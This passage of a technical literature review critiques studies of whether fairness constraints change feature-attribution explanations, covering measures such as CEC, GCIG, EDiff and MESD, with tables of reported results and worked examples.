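The German results for this loss are less convincing. To separate the effects of the two penalties, Popoola and Sheppard trained a network with only the CEC penalty. Its equalized odds gap was exactly zero, which they interpret as a sign that consistent use of features naturally promotes equal outcomes. But the network probably approved everyone, which would also make the gap zero. Its F1 score was 0.8235, which is what a classifier gets by approving everyone when 70% of borrowers are good risks (2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7).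 Popoola and Sheppard also report that stronger CEC penalties pushed networks towards nearly constant predictions.

The same experiment included a network with only the equalized odds penalty. Disparity fell only from 0.578 to 0.570, while the equalized odds gap widened from 0.26 to 0.35. The penalty did not make the decisions fairer, so the comparison does not show how fairer decisions affect attributions.

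### Problems with the reported increase

The increase in disparity looks larger when measured by the share of people in Regime B, who get the same decision as their match but different attributions. On the German data, this share was 68% without a constraint and about 90% under the three constraints that used repaired features, separate cut-offs or Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm. But another 24% of people in the unconstrained model were in Regime D, where both the decision and the attributions differ, so about 92% already had different attributions from their match. When a constraint gives matched people the same decision, they move from Regime D to Regime B even if no attribution changes. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this but still describe the move as a worsening. By that standard, a bank could make its results worse by approving everyone, because everyone in Regime D would move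 to Regime B.

The average CEC score does not have this problem, because it ignores decisions. However, the constraints that raised it on the income data also made the classifier much worse:

| Model for income | Equalized odds gap | AUROC | F1 | Share in Regime B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.124 | 0.907 | 0.678 | 67.8% |
| Repaired features | 0.297 | 0.734 | 0.505 | 91.4% |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.351 | 0.771 | 0.534 | 92.1% |
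| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.048 | 0.742 | 0.627 | 93.4% |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.907 | 0.682 | 66.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.158 | 0.895 | 0.657 | 67.2% |

Some of the fall in AUROC may be because certain methods output only a yes or a no, which ranks people less finely than a score does. But F1 also fell, and it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. A network that has learned little gives nearly arbitrary attributions, and two arbitrary attribution vectors over many features are usually almost perpendicular, which gives a disparity score of about 0.7. Disparity may therefore have risen because the classifiers got worse rather than because their decisions became fairer.

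Only Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm narrowed the equalized odds gap on the income data. Repairing features and using separate cut-offs more than doubled the gap, and the Lagrangian method and adversarial training widened it slightly. The last two left the disparity in explanations unchanged, but because they failed to narrow the gap, this is not evidence that successful constraints also leave the disparity unchanged.

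The result for separate cut-offs is especially puzzling. Changing the cut-offs does not change a score's attributions, yet the disparity roughly doubled on the synthetic data, from 0.293 to 0.601. Either the underlying network was different or the attributions were computed for something other than its score. In both cases, the cut-offs did not increase the disparity by changing how the score weighs features.

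Matched people also differ in features that the matching ignores. On the German data, Popoola and Sheppard matched people on 7 of 20 features. On the income data, they matched on capital gains and losses, weekly hours and occupation, but left out education and marital status because these may reveal gender. A single high-school graduate and a married university graduate would count as a perfect match if they had the same occupation, hours, and capital gains and losses. If the network uses education, the two people's attributions will differ, even if the network gives education the same weight for men and women. A constraint that makes a network rely more on education would increase the disparity even if the network treated men and women the same.

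Finally, CEC is a distance and has no direction, so a regulator cannot tell from the average which group is worse off. A network could score 0.6 because it undervalues women's experience or because it overvalues that experience to compensate for lower pay.

### Group-specific baselines and the equalized odds gap

In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard use a measure called group counterfactual integrated gradients (GCIG), which compares two explanations of a model's prediction for the same person, one computed from each group's baseline. This avoids imperfect matches, but the group-specific baselines still distort the comparison, so a model that applies one formula to everyone can still have a high score.

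They tested the same five constraints on data about German borrowers, reoffending, income and bank marketing. They also tested FairX, a training method that adds GCIG and an equalized odds penalty to the prediction error. FairX reduced GCIG on every dataset. On the income data, GCIG fell from 0.191 to 0.054, while the equalized odds gap stayed at 0.14 and F1 rose slightly. Attributions can therefore become more alike by this measure while the gap in error rates stays the same.

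Across all 140 results (seven methods, four datasets and five splits of each dataset), GCIG had a correlation of r = 0.244 with the equalized odds gap. A linear fit explained R² = 0.059, or about 6%, of the variation in GCIG. The weak relationship is positive, so models with more equal error rates tended to have slightly smaller attribution disparities. It also varied between datasets:

| Data | Correlation between GCIG and the equalized odds gap |
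|---|---|
| German credit | 0.383 |
| Bank marketing | 0.263 |
| Income | −0.018 |
| Reoffending | −0.117 |

These correlations do not isolate the effect of a constraint. They include the FairX models, whose training reduced GCIG directly. On the reoffending data, the average equalized odds gap was 0.023 for five of the seven methods, including the one with no constraint, which left little variation from which to estimate a correlation. The five splits of a dataset also share most of their training data, so the results are less independent than the reported p-values require.

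A more basic problem with the reoffending data is that one of the inputs probably revealed the outcome. The unconstrained network reached an F1 of 0.967, whereas *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 68% for a similar network on data from the same source. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but they are unlikely to differ this much here. The mortgage networks in the CEC experiments may have the same problem, since their AUROC was 0.998.

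Popoola and Sheppard used the reoffending data to test each penalty separately. Adding an equalized odds penalty raised GCIG from 0.030 to 0.034, which they describe as a 14% deterioration. The equalized odds gap stayed at 0.017, so the penalty did not make error rates more equal. AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.800, while F1 did not change. The GCIG increase of 0.004 is smaller than the standard deviations in their main comparison, which ranged from 0.006 to 0.038 on this dataset. In that comparison, the unconstrained network had a GCIG of 0.193, more than six times the 0.030 in this test. Because this large difference between the two unconstrained networks is unexplained, a change of 0.004 is weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

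### Cases in which the constraint worked

A constraint's effect on attributions is worth measuring only if it made decisions fairer. In Popoola and Sheppard's two papers, 8 of the 40 combinations of constraint and dataset narrowed the equalized odds gap by at least a third. (The CEC paper defines this gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, and the GCIG paper as their sum.)

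| Measure and data | Constraint | Equalized odds gap | Attribution disparity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEC, German credit | Adversarial | 0.210 → 0.135 | 0.559 → 0.556 | 0.826 → 0.818 |
| CEC, income | Agarwal and colleagues | 0.124 → 0.048 | 0.478 → 0.600 | 0.678 → 0.627 |
| CEC, synthetic | Agarwal and colleagues | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.293 → 0.624 | 0.937 → 0.964 |
| CEC, synthetic | Adversarial | 0.049 → 0.026 | 0.293 → 0.292 | 0.937 → 0.939 |
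| GCIG, German credit | Agarwal and colleagues | 0.333 → 0.160 | 0.190 → 0.213 | 0.830 → 0.825 |
| GCIG, German credit | Adversarial | 0.333 → 0.217 | 0.190 → 0.152 | 0.830 → 0.827 |
| GCIG, income | Agarwal and colleagues | 0.142 → 0.061 | 0.191 → 0.245 | 0.669 → 0.627 |
| GCIG, bank marketing | Agarwal and colleagues | 0.076 → 0.050 | 0.169 → 0.120 | 0.538 → 0.449 |

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm raised the disparity in four of five cases, though on the German data the increase was smaller than the standard deviation of the unconstrained result. Adversarial training left the disparity unchanged in two cases and reduced it in one. The synthetic data provide the best evidence that a successful constraint can increase disparity, because F1 improved while CEC more than doubled. But their algorithm draws one of several classifiers at random for each prediction, so its attributions may not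 be comparable with those of a single network. Eight cases, several of them from the same data, are also too few to establish a difference between the two methods.

### Attributions averaged over whole groups

Yang and Howe averaged the attributions within each group and compared the averages. They made this comparison into a loss term, GroupWise Attribution Divergence (GWAD), for training neural networks, and tested it against existing fairness penalties, which penalize unfair decisions. The fairness penalties tended to reduce the divergence in attributions too. Combining both kinds of penalty improved on either alone, and controlling the attributions tended to preserve accuracy. They also showed that average attributions can still differ between groups when a model's decisions are fair.

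Their theoretical result concerns regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a category. They prove that, under moderate assumptions, controlling attributions influences fairness in some circumstances, or controlling fairness influences attributions. This result does not guarantee that a fairness penalty will reduce attribution divergence, so their finding that penalties tend to do so is purely empirical.

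In some explanation methods, a prediction equals a shared baseline plus the sum of the feature attributions. With these methods, if each feature has the same average attribution in two groups, the groups also have the same average prediction. The reverse doesn't always hold, because differences in the attributions of several features can cancel out. This may be why controlling attributions can also make predictions fairer.

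Average attributions for whole groups also reflect differences in circumstances, such as lower incomes among women. A fairness penalty can reduce the resulting gap by giving income less weight for everyone. Yang and Howe's finding is therefore compatible with a model that used the same formula for both groups before and after the constraint.

### Influence that moves to associated features

A constraint can change which features matter without creating different rules for different groups. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination when influence shifts to features associated with a protected attribute such as race. Their simplest example is a lender that sets interest rates by salary x₁ and race z:

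rate = β − x₁ − z

Suppose the lender drops race from the inputs but keeps a postcode feature x₂, which has a correlation of r with race and none with salary. With all features in standard units, the best linear model is then

rate = β − x₁ − r x₂.

Postcode had no influence on the original rates but now acts as a proxy for race. It gets more weight when it correlates more strongly with race.

Fairness constraints can have a similar effect even when past decisions did not discriminate. In one of Grabowicz and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depends only on a feature X₂, which has a correlation of 0.5 with group membership. A second feature, X₁, has no effect on the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm gave X₁ more influence as the researchers increased its correlation with the group, because a model can use X₁ to offset the group difference in X₂. If X₁ has a correlation of 0.8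 with the group, for example, the score X₂ − 0.625 X₁ has the same average in both groups, because 0.5 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0. The model can then keep using X₂, which predicts the outcome, and still satisfy demographic parity.

Grabowicz and colleagues also tested several constraints on data about reoffending, German credit and income. They measured the average size of the SHAP values for the protected attribute and for the features most correlated with it, such as age and the number of prior offences in the reoffending data. Most of the constrained models had smaller demographic parity gaps than the researchers' own method. But they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one correlated feature, and they were significantly less accurate. (To make the racial bias easier to see, the researchers had removed 500 African-American defendants who did not reoffend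 from the data.)

Their own method first trains a model with the protected attribute as an input. It then averages each person's prediction over the population's mix of groups, as if their race or gender were unknown. In the lending example, this replaces z with its average, so everyone's rate includes the same amount for race and the postcode gets no weight. The method removes the attribute's direct influence and preserves the influence of the other features, so any gap that those features cause remains.

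All of these models were logistic regressions, which use the same weights for everyone. Two people with the same inputs therefore get the same attributions as each other, whether or not the model is constrained. Grabowicz and colleagues found a change in what the model relies on overall, which would not show up in a measure that compares people from different groups who have the same inputs.

### Matched pairs and significance tests

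In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) define a fair decision process as one that applies similar logic to similar people from different groups. To measure this, they draw 50 people at random from each group and match each with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs. They compute SHAP values for everyone and test whether the two groups' values come from the same distribution. They consider the process unfair if the test's p-value is 0.05 or less.

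The researchers first trained neural networks using only features that were weakly correlated with the group. All nine networks passed the test, but two had large demographic parity gaps, of 14 points on Dutch data and 18 points on reoffending data. An ordinary network for predicting income failed with a p-value of 0.012, although the differences between groups in its true and false positive rates averaged 9 points, below the researchers' threshold of 10. Popoola and Sheppard conclude in their survey that fair outcomes and a fair process are independent. The examples show that neither guarantees the other, but a constraint on one could still change the other.

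A p-value is also a poor measure of the size of a disparity, because the same disparity would give a smaller p-value with more pairs. If the groups' attributions came from the same distribution and the samples were unrelated, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average p-values for these networks were mostly close to 1, probably because matched people resemble each other more than unrelated people do. A test that ignores the matching can therefore miss real but modest differences.

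Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing one kind of fairness affects the other. They retrained networks on seven datasets with an added penalty for differences between matched people's attributions. All the networks had group membership as an input.

| Data | p-value: ordinary → with penalty | Demographic parity gap: ordinary → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
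| Bar exam | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 |
| Reoffending | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 |
| Average of all seven | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 |

The parity gap narrowed on six of the seven datasets, and average accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With a stronger penalty, the gap on the income data fell to 0.055.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training networks for demographic parity with three methods, including adversarial training and Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm. The networks' decision process came to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the other group's advantage in the data. This finding shows the direction of the disparity, which CEC does not. A constrained model may equalise its decisions through attribution disparity, and whether that counts as bias or as a correction depends on whether the original differences were unjust.

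### How measure, constraint and dataset affect the result

The same constraint can reduce one measure of attribution disparity and increase another. The bank, for example, first scored applicants by weighting income and savings at 2 each, then changed the weights to −0.4 and 0.8 to close the gap in average scores. The differences between the groups' average attributions added up to 3 before the change and 0.8 after it, so a measure based on group averages, as in Yang and Howe's work, would show a large improvement.

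Two matched applicants from different groups both have an income one unit above the baseline. One has savings 0.5 units above the baseline, and the other 0.25 units.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant's attributions | (2, 1) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Second applicant's attributions | (2, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| CEC score | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The constraint increased the disparity measured by CEC. The attributions became smaller, but CEC does not account for their size, and the difference in savings now affects their direction more. Both sets of weights apply to everyone, so neither result is evidence of different treatment.

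A constraint's effect also depends on the model. An ordinary logistic regression uses the same feature weights for everyone, so a constraint can only change them for all groups at once, whereas a neural network can satisfy the constraint with different rules for each group. Strong constraints may make decisions nearly constant, so that the attributions describe only the small variation left in the score.

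The gap in decisions has different sources in different datasets. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the ordinary network trained on income data gave men a higher score for being men. A constraint could narrow that gap by removing the advantage, which would make the attributions of similar men and women more alike. On the reoffending data, the ordinary network already passed the test for a fair process, but its demographic parity gap was 24 points, and making the attributions still more alike did not narrow it. To close that gap, a constraint would probably have to make the network treat the groups differently or give less weight to features that differ between them, such as prior offences. Treating the groups differently would increase attribution disparity between matched people, while giving those features less weight would reduce the difference in average attributions.

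## Training for fair decisions and fair explanations together

If a fairness constraint makes explanations less equal, developers may be able to prevent this by adding a second penalty, for unequal explanations, to the training loss. The CEC and GCIG losses, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm and the combined penalties tested by Yang and Howe all use such a penalty.

Researchers disagree about the trade-offs that joint training requires. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard describe the conflict between fairness, accuracy and explainability as structural rather than just an engineering problem. If they are right, a model that improves on two of these should usually get worse on the third. If joint training can make both decisions and explanations fair with little loss of accuracy, then constraining decisions to be fair doesn't have to make explanations less fair.

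### Pareto frontiers and hypervolume

Each penalty strength produces a different model, so comparing two training methods means comparing two sets of models. For example, a hospital might train three versions of a diagnostic classifier and measure the balanced accuracy of each, which is the average of the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
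|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The hospital can discard model 3, because model 2 is both more accurate and fairer. Model 1 is more accurate than model 2 but less fair, so the choice between them depends on priorities. These two models form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on every goal.

Hypervolume summarises a frontier in one number. With two goals, it is the area between the frontier and a deliberately bad reference point, here a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 1. Model 1 covers a rectangle with area 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.288, and model 2 covers one with area 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.266. The rectangles overlap by 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.252, so the hypervolume is 0.288 + 0.266 − 0.252 = 0.302. If a new training method improved model 2 to an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.04, the hypervolume would rise about 1.3%, to 0.306.

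Adding a model to a set can never reduce its hypervolume. A method that gets more attempts therefore has an advantage.

### An attribution penalty in 960 medical-imaging models

Özbulak and colleagues trained image classifiers on two tasks. One was to recognise malignant skin lesions in men and women, and the other was to detect glaucoma in Asian, Black and White patients. They used three existing penalties for the equalized odds gap, called MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd, and trained models with each penalty both alone and together with an attribution penalty:

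total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × equalized odds penalty + λ₂ × attribution penalty

The attribution penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between groups in the contributions to the score. This sum can be large even when the differences cancel out in the score. The table shows the effect of adding the penalty. The last three columns describe one selected operating point per method, and the equalized odds gap is in percentage points.

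| Data and existing penalty | Gain in hypervolume | Equalized odds gap | Attribution disparity | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, MeanEodd | 7.02% | 5.5 → 4.2 | 0.427 → 0.178 | 0.74 → 0.35 |
| Skin lesions, Fairret | 1.49% | 5.9 → 3.8 | 0.457 → 0.263 | 0.63 → 0.45 |
| Skin lesions, DiffEodd | 10.57% | 6.0 → 3.7 | 0.376 → 0.216 | 0.78 → 0.44 |
| Glaucoma, MeanEodd | 4.14% | 8.3 → 6.1 | 0.298 → 0.054 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
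| Glaucoma, Fairret | 2.24% | 8.3 → 7.2 | 0.292 → 0.098 | 0.68 → 0.29 |
| Glaucoma, DiffEodd | 2.58% | 7.2 → 6.6 | 0.266 → 0.049 | 0.83 → 0.44 |

The equalized odds gap fell by between 9.0% and 38.7%, and attribution disparity fell by between 42.5% and 82.0%, while balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. These results show no conflict between fair decisions, similar attributions and accuracy.

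The cancellation ratios also show that models with only an equalized odds penalty relied heavily on cancellation. Özbulak and colleagues do not give the ratio for models without any penalty, so it is unclear whether the equalized odds penalty caused this reliance.

The comparison gives joint training an advantage, however. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths of each existing penalty but 25 combinations of strengths for each joint method, so the joint methods had five times as many chances to produce a good model. The researchers measured hypervolume on the test data. All six confidence intervals for the gain lie above zero, but they do not correct for the joint methods' extra chances. Each interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect if random variation helps the larger set of models more.

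The operating points have the same problem. For each method, the researchers chose the model and cut-off with the smallest equalized odds gap on the test data, among those with balanced accuracy at most one point below the best unconstrained result. The smallest of 25 noisy gaps will usually be smaller than the smallest of five. Choosing cut-offs this way also made a large difference. The operating point for MeanEodd on skin lesions would have a hypervolume of 0.306 by itself, whereas all the MeanEodd models together reached only 0.245 with a fixed cut-off. Selecting settings on separate validation data, with the same number of attempts for each method, would have avoided both problems.

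Model selection is less likely to explain the large falls in attribution disparity, because the researchers did not choose models by that measure. But the attribution penalty also limits unfair decisions, because the absolute score gap can never exceed the sum of the absolute differences in contributions. Reducing that sum lowers the maximum possible score gap. Some of the improvement in equalized odds may therefore simply come from a stronger overall fairness constraint. Özbulak and colleagues trained models with the attribution penalty alone but give no separate figures for them.

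The penalty is defined for a linear final layer. A nonlinear layer would need another attribution method, which would have to run at every training step. The contributions are also those of the network's internal features, not of parts of the image, so making them more equal does not guarantee that the explanations a doctor sees become more alike.

### Explanation Difference

*Explanation Difference* (Germino, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares each person with a copy who differs only in a protected attribute such as sex. Its measure, EDiff, adds up the absolute differences between the pair's feature attributions, then averages these totals over everyone. If a woman's income adds 6 points to her score and her debt subtracts 8, but for her male copy they add 10 and subtract 5, these two features add 4 + 3 = 7 to her total before averaging.

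The copy avoids the imperfect matches of CEC and the group-specific baselines of GCIG. But EDiff only detects direct use of the protected attribute. A model without that attribute as an input would score close to zero however much it relied on proxies such as hair length. The comparison omits the simplest competitor, an ordinary network trained without the attribute.

The training loss has three equally weighted parts: one minus F1, the demographic parity gap and EDiff. The F1 part discourages the network from giving everyone the same decision. Because ordinary SHAP is too slow to run throughout training, Germino and colleagues use FastSHAP, a second network that trains alongside the classifier and learns to produce SHAP values in a single pass. On the largest dataset, training still took 1,545 seconds, compared with 36 for a network trained only for F1. Calculating EDiff on a sample that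 grew from 5% to 50% of people reduced the training time to 225 seconds and hardly changed the results.

The nine datasets ranged from 173 diabetes patients to 60,420 people in a Dutch census. Germino and colleagues ranked nine methods on each of ten random splits. The table shows average ranks for seven of the methods, where 1 is best. The last column uses a different measure of attribution disparity, Wang and colleagues' comparison of matched pairs.

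| Method | F1 | Demographic parity gap | EDiff | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Separate cut-offs | 7.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Repaired features | 2.3 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| EDiff alone | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Three-part loss | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

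Adversarial training and Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm both ranked worse on EDiff than the ordinary network. The three-part loss matched Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm on demographic parity, and ranked much better on EDiff and slightly better on F1. However, it ranked well behind the ordinary network on prediction.

In a separate comparison of eight versions of the loss, adding the EDiff term to a loss for F1 and demographic parity worsened the F1 rank from 2.5 to 4.2, but improved the parity rank from 5.3 to 4.3 and the EDiff rank from 6.1 to 4.6. In these experiments, making explanations more similar therefore reduced accuracy without making decisions less fair.

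The same comparison shows that a poor classifier can easily get a good EDiff score. A network trained only for demographic parity ranked 2.2 on EDiff, better than one trained only for EDiff, which ranked 3.8, but neither predicted well. When a classifier's output barely varies between people, its attributions are small, and so are the differences between those attributions.

Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. Germino and colleagues chose an example from the law-school data to show the best and worst models of a single trial. Both had a demographic parity gap below 0.3 points, but EDiff was 0.43 with adversarial training and 0.03 with the three-part loss. The adversarial network lowered men's scores for being men, which offset their advantage on other features.

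The researchers also tried every possible weighting of F1, demographic parity and EDiff. Their method ranked first for 59% of the weightings, compared with 17% for the runner-up. It had a built-in advantage, because none of the competing methods was trained on EDiff.

### Searching for equally stable explanations

In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard aim to reduce a gap in explanation quality instead of a disparity in attributions. They average each person's SHAP and LIME attributions. To measure how stable these are, they alter copies of the person's data by adding noise to some features and replacing others with a baseline such as the mean. The stability score is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the attributions before and after the changes. For two groups, GESD is the difference in average stability. If d is 0.25 for every man and 1 for every woman, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and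 GESD is 0.3.

GESD depends on the size of the attributions. If they were all half as large, d would also halve and GESD would fall to 0.22, even though the explanations would be just as unstable relative to their size. As with EDiff, a model whose scores hardly vary can therefore appear fairer.

Popoola and Sheppard's procedure, FEU, uses an evolutionary search instead of adding GESD to the training loss. The search trains networks with different learning rates, training lengths and cut-offs. It keeps the networks on the Pareto frontier for AUROC, demographic parity and GESD, and combines their settings to produce new candidates.

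FEU had the highest AUROC on three of four datasets, but reweighting the training data gave the smallest GESD on three and tied with FEU on the fourth. On student mathematics marks, FEU reduced GESD to 0.004, compared with 0.07 for adversarial training. However, FEU had a lower AUROC (0.91 versus 0.94) and a much wider demographic parity gap (16 versus 3 points).

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm and reweighting used logistic regression, while FEU and adversarial training used neural networks. The simpler model may account for the more equal stability. The comparison also had no unconstrained model, so the results do not show how any of the constraints affected GESD.

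A related measure, MESD (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), covers intersecting groups, such as Black women. Explanations can be equally stable for men and women, and for Black and White people, but less stable for Black women. MESD scales all attributions to the same total size so that their magnitude doesn't affect the result, and it calculates stability separately for each true outcome.

Intersecting groups can be very small, so MESD moves each group's average towards the average for everyone with the same outcome:

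adjusted stability = n / (n + λ) × group average + λ / (n + λ) × overall average

Here n is the number of people in the group with that outcome. With λ = 50 and an overall average stability of 0.75, a group of 10 people with a stability of 0.65 would get an adjusted stability of 0.73. A group of 950 people would stay very close to its own average. The adjustment reduces noise, but it would also hide most of a real problem in a small group.

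All methods in this study used the same neural network, so the comparison with an unconstrained model is more informative. UEF is an evolutionary search like FEU, and MESD is one of the three measures it optimizes.

| Data and measure | Unconstrained | Reweighting | Agarwal and colleagues | Adversarial | UEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: demographic parity gap | 0.305 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.245 | 0.127 |
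| Income: MESD | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 0.0043 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| Reoffending: demographic parity gap | 0.260 | 0.257 | 0.073 | 0.257 | 0.055 |
| Reoffending: MESD | 0.0156 | 0.0153 | 0.0163 | 0.0146 | 0.0034 |
| German credit: demographic parity gap | 0.315 | 0.262 | 0.146 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| German credit: MESD | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Reweighting and adversarial training had almost no effect on MESD. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm sharply narrowed the parity gap and raised MESD on the income and German data. But its AUROC on the income data fell from 0.900 to 0.669, and its random choice between classifiers might also make explanations less stable. Even the increase in MESD from 0.0012 to 0.0043 is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1.

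These scores may understate the gaps between groups. On the reoffending data, the unconstrained network had a stability of 0.73 in one of the four groups and 0.85 to 0.88 in the others, yet its average MESD was only 0.0156. MESD counts only the riskiest pairs of groups, and it defines a pair's risk by the less stable group, so the three pairs that contain the least stable group have the same risk. If the threshold is set at the riskiest third of pairs, for example, it equals the risk these three pairs share. None of them exceeds it, and the formula gives zero however wide the gap is.

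On the income data, UEF reduced MESD and the parity gap while F1 rose from 0.652 to 0.722 and AUROC hardly changed. Across all three datasets, UEF was on the Pareto frontier in 12 of 15 tests, compared with 8 for adversarial training and 7 for the unconstrained network. But the search evaluated its candidates on the test data, so its results look better than they would on new people.

UEF did not remove every trade-off. On the German data, changing the priorities used to choose a solution from the frontier cut the parity gap from about 0.11 to 0.02 but raised MESD from about 0.0001 to 0.0007, with almost no effect on AUROC. The smaller parity gap seems worth the 0.0006 increase in the stability gap, if MESD can be trusted.

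### Separating human rationales from the fairness constraint

Adversarial training alone narrowed the plausibility gap for RoBERTa on hate speech. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* also reports a version that learns from human rationales, the words people marked as reasons for a label. An extra output layer predicts which words people marked, and wrong predictions increase the loss. The table shows plausibility with integrated gradients and with SHAP.

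| Training | Plausibility: integrated gradients | Plausibility: SHAP | Gap: integrated gradients | Gap: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With rationales | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With adversary | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The improvement from the first row to the last comes partly from learning from rationales, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the effect of the fairness constraint. Learning from rationales is not a fairness constraint, because it teaches the model which words matter to people without requiring anything to be equal between groups. With integrated gradients, rationales alone raised plausibility by 0.03, and the adversary alone raised it by 0.01. The adversary reduced the gap more, by 0.022 compared with 0.006 for rationales.

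However, the contribution of rationales is uncertain. The version with rationales but no adversary appears again in a test of different adversary strengths, this time with a plausibility of 0.55 and a gap of 0.061. The two plausibility scores reported for this version differ by as much as rationales improved plausibility, and the two gaps differ by more than rationales improved the gap.

In the same test, raising the adversary's weight from 0 to 1 reduced the gap from 0.061 to 0.024 and increased plausibility from 0.55 to 0.60. F1 fell from 0.754 to 0.733 as the explanations became more equal, although the main comparison showed no loss of accuracy. The test used a single random seed, so the drop in F1 is uncertain.

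### Penalising reliance on sensitive words

An attribution penalty can also serve as the fairness constraint. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) penalise hate-speech classifiers for relying on words that identify a person's race, gender or religion. They exclude texts with slurs, since a slur can be legitimate evidence of hate. The loss is the prediction error plus α times the average size of the attributions for identity words.

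They measured differences between groups in accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. They also measured individual unfairness, which is how much the predicted probability changes when a text refers to a different group, such as Christians instead of Muslims.

Existing methods often improved one measure but worsened another. For example, training BERT on additional copies of texts with the group words swapped reduced individual unfairness by race from 3.2 to 0.5 but increased the disparity in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. The attribution penalty consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effect on the other measures varied. For example, it reduced individual unfairness for race and the disparity in accuracy for gender.

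Combining the penalty with existing methods worked better than using either alone, which shows that attributions can help make decisions fairer. But the penalty does not compare explanations between groups, so this does not show that the resulting explanations are equally good for everyone.

### Improving the measure without changing the reasoning

The main objection to all of these methods is that training on a measure of explanations may improve the measure without changing how the model makes decisions. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two internal features, and group A's average is 2 higher on the first and 2 lower on the second. The score gap is zero, but the attribution disparity that Özbulak and colleagues penalise is 4. If the network instead stores the sum and the difference of these features, with weights of 1 and 0, every patient gets the same score as before, but the attribution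 disparity is zero.

A network with a flexible enough encoder can always rearrange its internal features in this way, so a lower disparity alone does not show that the network reaches its decisions differently. The smaller equalized odds gap is better evidence, because rearranging the features would not change any decisions. However, the unequal number of attempts in the experiment casts doubt on this result in particular.

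A classifier trained with EDiff might learn to exploit errors in the FastSHAP network that trains alongside it. On four of the nine datasets, that network did not get better at approximating SHAP values during training. Germino and colleagues therefore measured the final EDiff scores with a new FastSHAP network fitted to the finished classifier, and the improvement remained. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from exploiting errors specific to the first network, but errors common to both networks could still affect the result.

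The matched-pairs measure is a more independent test, and its results are mixed, so improving one measure of attribution disparity does not reliably improve another. The network trained on EDiff alone had the best EDiff rank of the nine methods but the second-worst rank on matched pairs. In the comparison of loss terms, adding EDiff to a loss for F1 worsened the matched-pairs rank from 4.2 to 4.7, but adding it to a loss for F1 and demographic parity improved the rank from 4.2 to 3.5.

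In the hate-speech study, training used neither integrated gradients nor SHAP, yet the plausibility gap narrowed with both. This suggests that the improvement is not an artifact of one explanation method, but it does not show that the explanations are faithful.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested the objection most directly. They checked whether explanations could still identify unfair predictions in BERT models trained to rely less on words about race. For each of many explanation methods, they calculated the correlation between a prediction's measured reliance on sensitive words and its individual unfairness. The correlation fell considerably for attention-based methods, especially when the training penalty had also used attention. Integrated gradients became less informative after training with gradient-based penalties. Methods that measure how the output changes when a word is removed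 remained reliable, as did several that measure the overall size of a word's gradient.

Training on an explanation can make that explanation worse at detecting bias, while other explanations can still detect it. This differs from earlier results by Dimanov and colleagues, who found that models could hide their reliance on sensitive features. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study judging explanations only by the size of attributions, not by how those attributions relate to unfairness.

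Individual unfairness also helps answer the objection, because measuring it requires no explanation. If swapping the group words changes the output less after training, the model's behaviour has changed. But this test covers only the swapped words, so a model that stopped using "Muslim" and relied on "mosque" instead could pass it. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can never certify a fair decision process, and in *MESD* they concede that stable explanations do not prove consistent reasoning. Explanation penalties can still be useful in training if developers judge the result by the model's behaviour and by explanation methods they did not train on.

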